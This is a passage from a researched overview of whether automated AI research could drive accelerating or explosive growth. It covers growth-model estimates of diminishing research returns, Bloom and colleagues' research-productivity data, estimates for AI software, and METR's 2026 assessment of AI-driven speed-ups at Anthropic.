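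The *GATE* simulations still produce very fast growth, because AI gradually takes over the remaining tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, world output may grow by more than 20% a year once AI can perform 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the forecaster's threshold for explosive growth, when AI can perform about 50–70%. They also tested three obstacles together: investors who are unsure how far automation can go, AI developers who capture only part of the benefits of their research, and workers who cannot change tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and became explosive around full automation.

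The model's timing is much less believable than this relationship between automation and growth. With its default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. If the model assumes that investors are uncertain and developers capture only part of the benefits, investment falls to about 15% of output, which is still far above the real level. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but accept that investors may know of obstacles the model omits. Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description rather than precise predictions.

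*GATE* leaves out one of the loops that Davidson and colleagues include, in which AI speeds up research on technology outside hardware and software. The *GATE* paper explains that adding this effect would lead to hyperbolic growth under many parameter values, and that infinite future consumption would be hard for the model's planner to handle. The omission makes the model more conservative, but *GATE* therefore cannot be used to test whether an economy with all four loops would grow explosively.

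### How likely each loop is to accelerate

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, has published rough probabilities for the separate loops. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask whether each increment of progress would arrive sooner than the last if AI had fully automated the work of improving AI.

| Loop | Their view of r | Probability that it sustains acceleration alone |
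|---|---|---|
| AI develops better software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| AI designs better chips | comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| AI and robots build more chips | robustly above 1 | about 80% |

The even odds for software fit the threshold of about 100% in the later paper, since both reflect an r close to 1. For chip technology, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill begin with an r of about 5 for all research inputs. They assume that thinking, as opposed to equipment and other physical inputs, accounts for 60% of those inputs, which lowers r to about 3. They double this to 6 because better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI. They then reduce it to about 4 because returns will probably fall, and somewhat further because experts think current chip designs are nearing physical limits. They give the loop a probability of only 65% despite such a high central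 estimate, which shows how little they trust these adjustments.

The argument for chip production does not depend on research data. If robots can do all the work of building chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. That alone gives steady exponential growth, and any improvement in robot technology makes growth accelerate. In the later paper's condition, fully automated production likewise contributes exactly 1, and a small contribution from research pushes the total above the threshold. Scarce raw materials could weaken the loop, although innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

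When loops operate together, the note adds their values of r, a rule taken from an early presentation of the same growth model. It puts the probability of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and about 90% for all three loops. If the estimates for the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one loop could accelerate alone would already be 82% for the first two and 96% for all three. The note's figures are lower because they allow for causes that would weaken several loops at once. For example, all three would be weaker if extra intelligence did little to speed up research.

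The note describes itself as rough and excludes regulation and other human decisions that might slow AI down. It also predicts that r will eventually fall below 1 in every loop, as technology approaches physical limits. The note and the later paper share an author and much of the same mathematics, so they are not independent evidence.

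## How fast research productivity has fallen across the economy

Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth uses an r of 0.32 for the whole economy and 5 for computer chips. Both values match estimates by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Their 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at the American economy as a whole, at chips, crops and medicine, and at individual firms. In almost every case, it found that a constant research effort could not keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year.

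### How they measure research effort and ideas

A simple count of researchers leaves out laboratories and materials, and it counts great and mediocre scientists equally. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the average earnings of American men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired. Better-paid researchers count for more, and a machine that costs ten such salaries counts as ten researchers.

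The resulting r describes the return to all research spending, including equipment. AI that replaced only the thinking would increase just part of that input, so Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill multiplied their chip estimate by 60%.

Dividing research spending by wages instead of prices avoids mistaking rising wages for falling research productivity. Suppose a country with a constant population always spends 3% of its income on research, and its technology grows at a steady rate. When income per person doubles, inflation-adjusted research spending doubles too, but it pays for the same number of researchers. Dividing growth by that spending would suggest that research productivity had halved, even though the same number of researchers were sustaining the same growth. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used GDP per person in place of wages.

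Because ideas have no natural unit, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as whatever raises technology by a fixed percentage. The growth rate of technology then measures the flow of ideas. The paper acknowledges that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

They then estimate β by dividing the observed rate of decline in research productivity by the growth rate of technology. This works because, with λ set to 1, the growth equation makes research productivity proportional to A^(−β), so it falls at β times the growth rate of technology.

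### The whole economy

For the American economy, TFP growth measures progress, and national investment in "intellectual property products" measures effort. That investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films.

According to the working-paper version of the study by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while total factor productivity (TFP) growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year, halving roughly every 13 years. But it rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered faster than research effort increased.

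TFP grew by about 1.5% a year over the period. Dividing 5.1% by 1.5% gives a β of 3.4, the working paper's figure, and an r of 0.29. Later work uses a β of 3.1, which gives an r of 0.32. As a rough check, if TFP growth had been steady, r would equal 1.5% divided by 4.3%, or 0.35. This estimate is a little higher because it does not attribute the slowdown in TFP growth to research getting harder. All three calculations put r at about a third.

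A follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund (2020), cited by the blog Nintil, extends the finding beyond the United States.

### Computer chips

Since 1971, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. This is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. By 2014, the industry's research effort was 18 times its 1971 level, so research productivity had fallen by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

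The research data cover 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. Much of these firms' research has little to do with packing more transistors onto a chip. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% by 2010. When Bloom and colleagues scaled each firm's research by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors, the increase in research effort shrank from 18-fold to 8-fold. A broader count that gave less weight to conglomerates and makers of other kinds of chip raised the increase to 26-fold. At 35% annual growth, the 8-fold increase implies a β of 0.14 and an r of about 7.3, while the 26-fold increase implies a β of 0.22 and an r of about 4.6.

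Intel's own research effort rose 347-fold on the narrow count, mostly because the company started so small. In 1971 it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

### Crops, medicine and firms

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research effort on improving corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and research productivity fell 52-fold. Including research on pesticides and herbicides reduces the rise in effort to about fivefold and the fall in productivity to 12-fold. For cotton, research productivity falls with seed research alone but rises by 1.3% a year under the broader count. Yields grow so slowly that a modest change in what counts as research can change β by several points.

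The Food and Drug Administration has approved roughly the same number of new drugs each year, while the drug industry's research effort has risen ninefold since 1970. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity for particular diseases by comparing years of life saved with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. In 1985, each cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. But cancer research productivity had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder to find.

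The firm data come from publicly traded American companies. The economists measured research output by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Among 469 firms followed for three decades, research productivity measured by sales fell about ninefold. The main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, but the fall was still about eightfold when the economists included those firms and set their growth to 1%.

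Sales growth is a poor measure of ideas, though. A company can stop growing because its market is full or because rivals have copied its products, even if its researchers are as inventive as before. The firm data can't show whether ideas are getting harder to find or each idea is bringing its owner less growth. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that established companies may be shifting towards research that protects their market position without improving much.

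The table gives their β for every field in which they measured progress as a percentage, with r calculated as 1/β.

| Field | Annual change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (TFP) | −5.3% | 3.4 (3.1 in later work) | 0.29 (0.32) |
| Transistors per chip | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research only | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
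| Soybeans, seed research only | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | −4.4% | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Cotton, seed research only | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 | none, as ideas became easier to find |
| Wheat, seed research only | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Firms, by sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, by market value | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
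| Firms, by employment | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Firms, by sales per worker | −4.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

### Why chips have such mild diminishing returns

Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have a far lower β because β measures the extra difficulty per unit of progress, and chips have made far more progress. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling required only about 14% more researchers than the one before. TFP has doubled only about one and a half times since the 1930s. With β at 3.4, each doubling of TFP multiplied the effort needed for a given growth rate by more than ten.

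Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry moved fast through a series of problems, each only slightly harder than the last. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry moved this fast because demand was high. Almost every industry uses computers, so better chips were worth the rising cost of designing them.

However, the r of 5 is based on doublings of transistor numbers, while the feedback loop between chips and AI researchers depends on computing power per dollar. If each doubling of transistors raised computing power per dollar by only 41%, the r for the loop would be 2.5. The β of 0.4 that Almeida and colleagues took for semiconductors implies the same value. Both 5 and 2.5 are well above 1, but the lower value would halve the hardware term in Davidson and colleagues' condition.

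### The value of λ

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1. They argue that dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented recruits, and they note that economists do not agree on any other value.

The assumed value of λ has little effect on r. If λ were 0.75, the rise in research effort would count for less, and the estimate of β would fall to about 2.7 for the whole economy and 0.15 for chips. Dividing λ by β then gives an r of about 0.28 for the whole economy and 5.1 for chips, almost the same as before.

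Automated research could lower λ without changing β. The authors expect researchers to duplicate one another's work more if their number doubles within a year than if it doubles over decades, and AI might cause such a sudden increase. If λ fell to 0.5 during the increase while the β for chips stayed at 0.2, their r (λ/β) would be 2.5 for as long as the increase lasted.

### Objections to the data

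The most detailed criticism of the paper is a 2021 essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They first object to the paper's definition of an idea. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold after 1971 instead of falling 18-fold, because the number of transistors that chips gained each year grew more than a millionfold. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questions whether the paper's specification should be the benchmark.

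Bloom and his co-authors replied that they study exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards, and that ideas have no natural unit. The disagreement hardly affects estimates of r, because both results fit the same equation. With λ equal to 1, each researcher's absolute contribution is proportional to A^(1−β) and the percentage contribution to A^(−β). If A rises slightly more than a millionfold and β is about 0.2, the absolute contribution rises about 64,000-fold while the percentage contribution falls 18-fold.

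The definition matters more in medicine, where the paper switches from percentages to years of life saved because life expectancy has risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing the unit to fit past progress makes the flow of ideas look constant by design, so any increase in research effort appears as a fall in productivity. They also point out that the paper measures American TFP and crop yields in percentages, although both have grown roughly in a straight line.

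The economists answer that if even linear growth needs exponentially growing effort, exponential growth must be getting harder still. This is correct, but it complicates forecasts, because if TFP kept rising linearly while research effort grew at a constant percentage rate, no constant β would fit indefinitely and r would have to fall. About sixty years of slow growth are only weak evidence that r is falling.

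A second objection is that TFP is a bad measure of innovation. Between 1973 and 1982, American TFP fell by about 2%, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. Recessions might explain a single bad decade, but not why Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970 even though its income per person had doubled. TFP also leaves out the value of free products such as Wikipedia, which benefited readers but lowered measured output by displacing printed encyclopaedias.

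Bloom and colleagues accept that TFP also reflects how well an economy allocates its resources, but doubt that better data would change their basic finding. If technology had improved by 3% a year throughout, twice the measured rate, β would be 1.7 and r about 0.6. For r to reach 1, technology would have had to improve by about 5% a year. A smaller measurement error would be enough if the error grew over time, as Guzey and colleagues' examples from the internet suggest, because research productivity would also have fallen less.

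Measured output is still the right quantity for judging how much general research feeds back into AI, because uncounted benefits, such as those from a free encyclopaedia, do not pay for chips.

The third objection is that the 18-fold figure for chips is fragile. Guzey and colleagues reduce it in four steps:

- Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors lowers it to 8, as in the paper's own narrow count.
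- Assuming that half of the remaining research concerned solar cells, sensors and other uses lowers it to 4.
- Assuming that the best engineers left for software lowers it to 1.
- Assuming that older, more bureaucratic firms make research twice as hard lowers it to 0.5.

Only the first step uses data about chip research. Guzey and colleagues call the exercise hypothetical and think it extremely unlikely that every doubling took the same effort. The economists replied by asking whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

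This objection implies faster growth from automated research. If research effort had increased fourfold, β for chips would be about 0.09 and r about 11. The criticisms of TFP also imply a higher r than the standard estimate. If Guzey and colleagues are right about the data, the feedback from automation would be stronger than Davidson and colleagues assume, unless the slowdown has causes that automation wouldn't remove.

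### The case that effort has spread over more products

Guzey and colleagues also doubt that studies of single technologies can show whether ideas in general are getting harder to find. An economist a century or two ago would have had to study mechanical gears or electrical relays, and could not have foreseen the transistor. Bloom similarly said in an interview that individual fields obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear.

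This possibility is central to a rival family of theories called second-wave endogenous growth models. Philip Trammell describes them in *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a summary of his own paper. In these models, some research improves existing products and some creates new ones. Inventors need a monopoly to recover their costs, so when the population grows, firms develop more products instead of crowding into existing ones. The number of researchers per product stays constant, and so does the rate at which each product improves.

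If this account is right, the economy-wide β of 3.1 reflects a growing research workforce spread over more products, not how hard ideas are to find. A constant number of researchers working on a constant number of products could then sustain exponential growth indefinitely.

Bloom and colleagues studied corn and transistors partly to test this theory. If it were true, the research effort devoted to each product should have stayed roughly constant, but they found that it had risen many times over. They also used the economy-wide data to rule out the opposite extreme, in which products never improve and all growth comes from inventing new ones at constant research productivity.

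A mixture of the two passes both tests. Firms can replace products that have become too hard to improve, a point Trammell credits to Aghion and co-authors (2025). A study that follows the same product for forty years leaves out these replacements. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that research on new products stays as productive as ever because the number of people doing it does not grow. They consider this unlikely because no growth model explains why that number would stay constant while the population rises.

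Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity. He worries that people forecasting the effects of AI have relied too heavily on semi-endogenous models, partly because Jones, their main proponent, also happens to be interested in AI. He also mentions explanations that fit neither theory. A larger research workforce may devote more of its effort to capturing existing wealth, or red tape may have made researchers less productive. In both cases, the historical β would partly measure how institutions behave, and machines might or might not have the same problem.

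### Trammell's objection and its implications for AI

Trammell noticed that almost all second-wave models have an absurd implication. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, and the ten researchers on each product improve it by 2% a year. If growth is proportional to researchers per product, concentrating the same people on ten products would raise the rate to 20% a year, and concentrating them on one would raise it to 200%.

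Consumers would lose variety, but the models also have to assume that enough of the old products can make up for a lack of new ones. Otherwise, an economy with a fixed population and a fixed range of products would be extremely inefficient. Together, the two assumptions imply that an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough.

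Taken literally, the result requires products that economists can divide without limit and researchers who can change fields instantly. Trammell argues that even with realistic frictions, cutting the number of products and subsidising research on the rest would be extremely valuable. Any country, large firm or charity could have tried this, and he finds it implausible that such an enormous gain has been available all along.

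He identifies one second-wave model, by Alwyn Young (1998), that avoids the problem. In Young's model, adding researchers to the same product brings severely diminishing returns. Beyond a fixed minimum effort, progress rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of their number. A larger research workforce is therefore useful only if the range of products widens.

Trammell draws two possible outcomes for automated research from this. In the first, Young is broadly right, and no number of researchers can improve a given product faster than some maximum rate. Trammell finds this reasonable, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Full automation would still accelerate growth, because robots would build more robots and research would steadily increase how fast they do so. If output initially grew by 10% a year and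 that rate rose by 5% a year, growth would reach 30% after about 22 years. Growth would keep rising without limit but remain finite at every date, as in Aghion and colleagues' Type I explosion.

In the second outcome, the economy has been wasting most of its research on needless product variety. AI systems that coordinated well enough to concentrate on a few products could then produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago and could not build anything themselves. Trammell considers this much less plausible, because it would mean that hyperbolic growth was possible long before AI and nobody took advantage of it.

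## How steep diminishing returns are in AI research

Forecasts of automated AI research depend on r for AI software. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, so it is unclear from historical data whether automated software research would speed up or slow down. AI companies have recently begun to release data on how much their models help with research, and economists have used them to estimate the strength of the feedback directly.

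### Estimates from chess and computer vision

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r in fields where progress is well recorded. One case is Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers released frequent improvements between 2013 and 2024. The economists measured its efficiency by how much less computing power a later version needs to play as well as an earlier one.

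The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, as Bloom and colleagues did for the economy. This works well only if both efficiency and effort grow steadily, but Stockfish's efficiency fluctuated around a rising trend and then jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Erdil and colleagues therefore built statistical models in which progress follows the idea production function on average but also varies at random, and searched for the exponents that best fit the historical data.

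The estimated r is about 0.83 for chess and between 0.82 and 2.42 for computer vision. *GATE* summarises these results as an r of about 1.25 for software and uses that figure as its default.

These values lead to opposite forecasts. Suppose λ is 1 and AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. With an r of 0.83, each doubling of software efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 13%. With an r of 1.25, each doubling raises it by 15%, and with an r of 2.42, each doubling raises it by 50%.

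More data of the same kind might not narrow the range, because nobody knows which research effort to count. For chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who researches game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower count starts from a smaller base and often grows much faster, which leads to a lower estimate of r. Neither count includes any growth in the computing power that developers use for experiments.

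Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). Estimates of r from such data therefore rely heavily on the assumption that the idea production function is correct.

### Estimates for language models

For language models, the simple method needs only two growth rates, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, collects published estimates of both. Two of the estimates of software efficiency count only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, and Anson Ho and colleagues estimate threefold. Estimates for the whole development process are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

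Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The table divides each growth rate of software by each of these growth rates of research effort.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if effort doubles each year (low estimate for staff) | r if effort triples each year (high estimate for staff) | r if effort grows 3.3-fold each year (chips) |
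|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Most of the spread in estimates of r comes from disagreement about how fast software has improved. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose only 1.5-fold a year for small models, which would put r between 0.3 and 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. They acknowledge that effort may now be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that adds substantially to research effort and software progress has not sped up to match, r is lower than estimates based on historical figures.

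Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the same kind of ratio in a 2025 report for Forethought that assumes AI has fully automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work and that of Erdil and colleagues as evidence that β is above 0 for AI software. If so, any acceleration would have to come from a research workforce that grows as the software improves.

### Whether experiments count as research effort

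AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. By another estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

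Counting experiments as research effort has little effect on the historical estimate of r, because chips and staff have grown at similar rates. It affects forecasts far more, because AI can add researchers without adding chips for their experiments.

Suppose that each year the number of staff grows 2.5-fold, the number of chips grows 3.3-fold, and software efficiency triples. If research effort is measured by staff alone, r is 1.2, and fully automated research on a fixed number of chips would accelerate. If people instead account for a third of research effort and experiments for two thirds, total effort triples each year and r is 1.0. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between people and experiments, doubling the number of researchers raises total effort by only 26%, so the feedback from extra AI researchers has a strength of 1.0 × 1/3, or 0.33. If software efficiency rose tenfold a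 year, r would be 2.5 when measured by staff alone, but the feedback strength with experiments included would still be only 0.7.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that an r based on research spending has the same problem, because spending covers equipment as well as labour.

Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which could make up for the shortage of chips. The same paper argues that this does not by itself remove the bottleneck, because better software reduces the compute needed for experiments and final training runs in the same proportion. If a company uses the freed compute to train a more capable model, it may need larger experiments as well. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with the final training run.

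Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu treat computing power and researchers as separate inputs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their attempt to measure how easily one can replace the other was inconclusive, according to a later paper they co-wrote.

### The odds of acceleration

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI calculates the probability that software progress will keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, this happens only if efficiency and capability (the share of tasks AI can do) both improve fast enough.

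Increasing the share of research tasks AI can do and making AI more efficient cannot replace each other. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.61. If AI could do half of all research tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. If it could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold. With a fixed number of chips, research output can reach this higher limit only if efficiency rises as well.

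He estimates that the return for efficiency, which is r for AI labour per chip, is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he estimates 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns must exceed 1.

The capability estimate uses the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli combined this trend with data on how long different tasks take people to estimate how quickly the share of tasks that AI cannot do is shrinking.

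When he drew values at random from the uncertainty ranges, software progress kept accelerating in 49% of the draws, almost the same as the even odds Forethought gave. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. The rate of software progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and all the other inputs together for 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for software progress led to lasting acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

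The 49% is probably too high as an overall probability, because Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

### How strong the feedback is now

All of these estimates use past research to predict what automated research would do. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much each improvement in AI already adds to research, by putting numbers on the three-part test described earlier.

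Each of the three numbers corresponds to one step of the main loop, which runs from software efficiency to AI capabilities, then to research effort, and back to software efficiency. Their product is the strength of the loop. The measure of capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

| Step in the loop | Size of the effect | Source of the number |
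|---|---|---|
| 1% more research effort raises software efficiency | by 1% | both are assumed to triple each year |
| 1% more software efficiency raises the ECI | by 0.065 points | past relationship between the ECI and training compute |
| 1 more ECI point raises research effort | by about 9% | reports of how much AI helps Anthropic's staff |

The second row assumes that doubling software efficiency improves a model as much as doubling the computing power used to train it. One more ECI point then takes about 15% more software efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if each additional point raises research effort by at least that much.

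The 9% in the last row comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the company's first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

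Multiplying the three steps gives a loop strength of about 0.56, where 1 would sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also note that people's work is only part of research, so overall research effort rises less than people's productivity does.

If research effort had only doubled over the 16 points, the gain would be about 4% per point and the loop strength 0.28. The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers write suggests a gain of at least this size for individual researchers. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in code per person implies that individual productivity more than doubled, under standard economic assumptions.

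The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which the gain per point was probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite several signs that the loop is getting stronger. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, the models released in 2025 did better half the time, rising to 64% for Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026.

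In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not think the evidence for any one bottleneck is overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration also leaves out the slower feedback loops in which AI earns revenue that pays for more chips.

The main loop needs only the capabilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a case where AI improves quickly at work whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but more slowly at most other work. Software progress could then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy.

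### The argument that the loop is much weaker

Ramez Naam (2026), a futurist and science-fiction writer, estimated in September that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength the same way as Cunningham and colleagues, his estimate puts the loop's current strength between 0.1 and 0.2.

The difference could come mostly from how much AI helps researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 corresponds to research effort rising 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 ECI points, instead of fourfold. The smaller rise would be plausible if staff greatly overestimate how much AI helps them.

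Naam's evidence includes OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Without human help, OpenAI's models succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete unaided at least 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July 2026 than its average over the first seven months of the year. On METR's tests, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours. Naam also notes that in Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

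These figures are good evidence that AI research is harder to automate than benchmarks suggest. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because the length of task that AI can complete alone is a poor measure of its contribution. An assistant that needs correction every 15 minutes can still save a researcher hours, and can save more as it gets faster or makes fewer mistakes. Researchers may also give better models harder tasks, which would keep the success rate flat even if the models were improving. Naam accepts that OpenAI's tasks and METR's are not directly comparable.

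The ECI capability scale has no natural unit, and a different scale would change both the number of points gained from better software and the research effort added by each point. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these changes cancel when the two steps are multiplied together. An argument based on only one step, such as how quickly scores or task lengths rise, therefore cannot establish how strong the loop is.

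### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. They found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's own version of the ECI. They wrote that the company made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

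METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with high uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

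Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon contribute more. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

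METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its view changed several times as it received more information.

These findings are hard to check. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many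 of the conclusions but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up research.

Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up had already risen from at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 in September to about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Both figures come from its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, according to Mowshowitz. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. METR's estimate is therefore not independent of Anthropic's, and people outside the company cannot test the unreleased models.

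METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's February risk report. METR wrote that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and wording, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it fully. METR later compared the public version of an August risk report with internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

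The estimate of 1.9 could be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. METR also thinks that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. But if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further, the estimate would be too low for the near future.

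If the index is right, software progress has sped up by more than a factor of 1.9, because training compute also contributes to the index and did not speed up. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year across the industry. By their conversion, this and a yearly tripling of software efficiency together raise the ECI by about 17 points a year. To reach 1.9 times that rate without faster growth in training compute, software efficiency would have to rise about 30-fold a year, roughly three times its former growth rate in logarithmic terms. An increase this large may mean that something else, such as better training data, also contributed, or that the conversion does not apply to Anthropic's index.

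### Why a doubled pace does not show that r is above 1

In the idea production function, more research effort immediately raises the growth rate whatever the value of r, and r determines what happens afterwards. A larger AI workforce is enough for a one-time speed-up, but acceleration sustains itself only if the resulting progress enlarges the workforce enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research.

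Suppose r is 0.8, λ is 1, and research effort grows about fourfold a year, so that software efficiency triples each year. A company then introduces AI assistants that double its research effort overnight but never improve. The growth rate of software efficiency immediately doubles, but it is only about a third above its old level after six months and about 15% above after a year. The boost to growth fades quickly because software is improving fast, so researchers soon reach the harder problems they would otherwise have met later.

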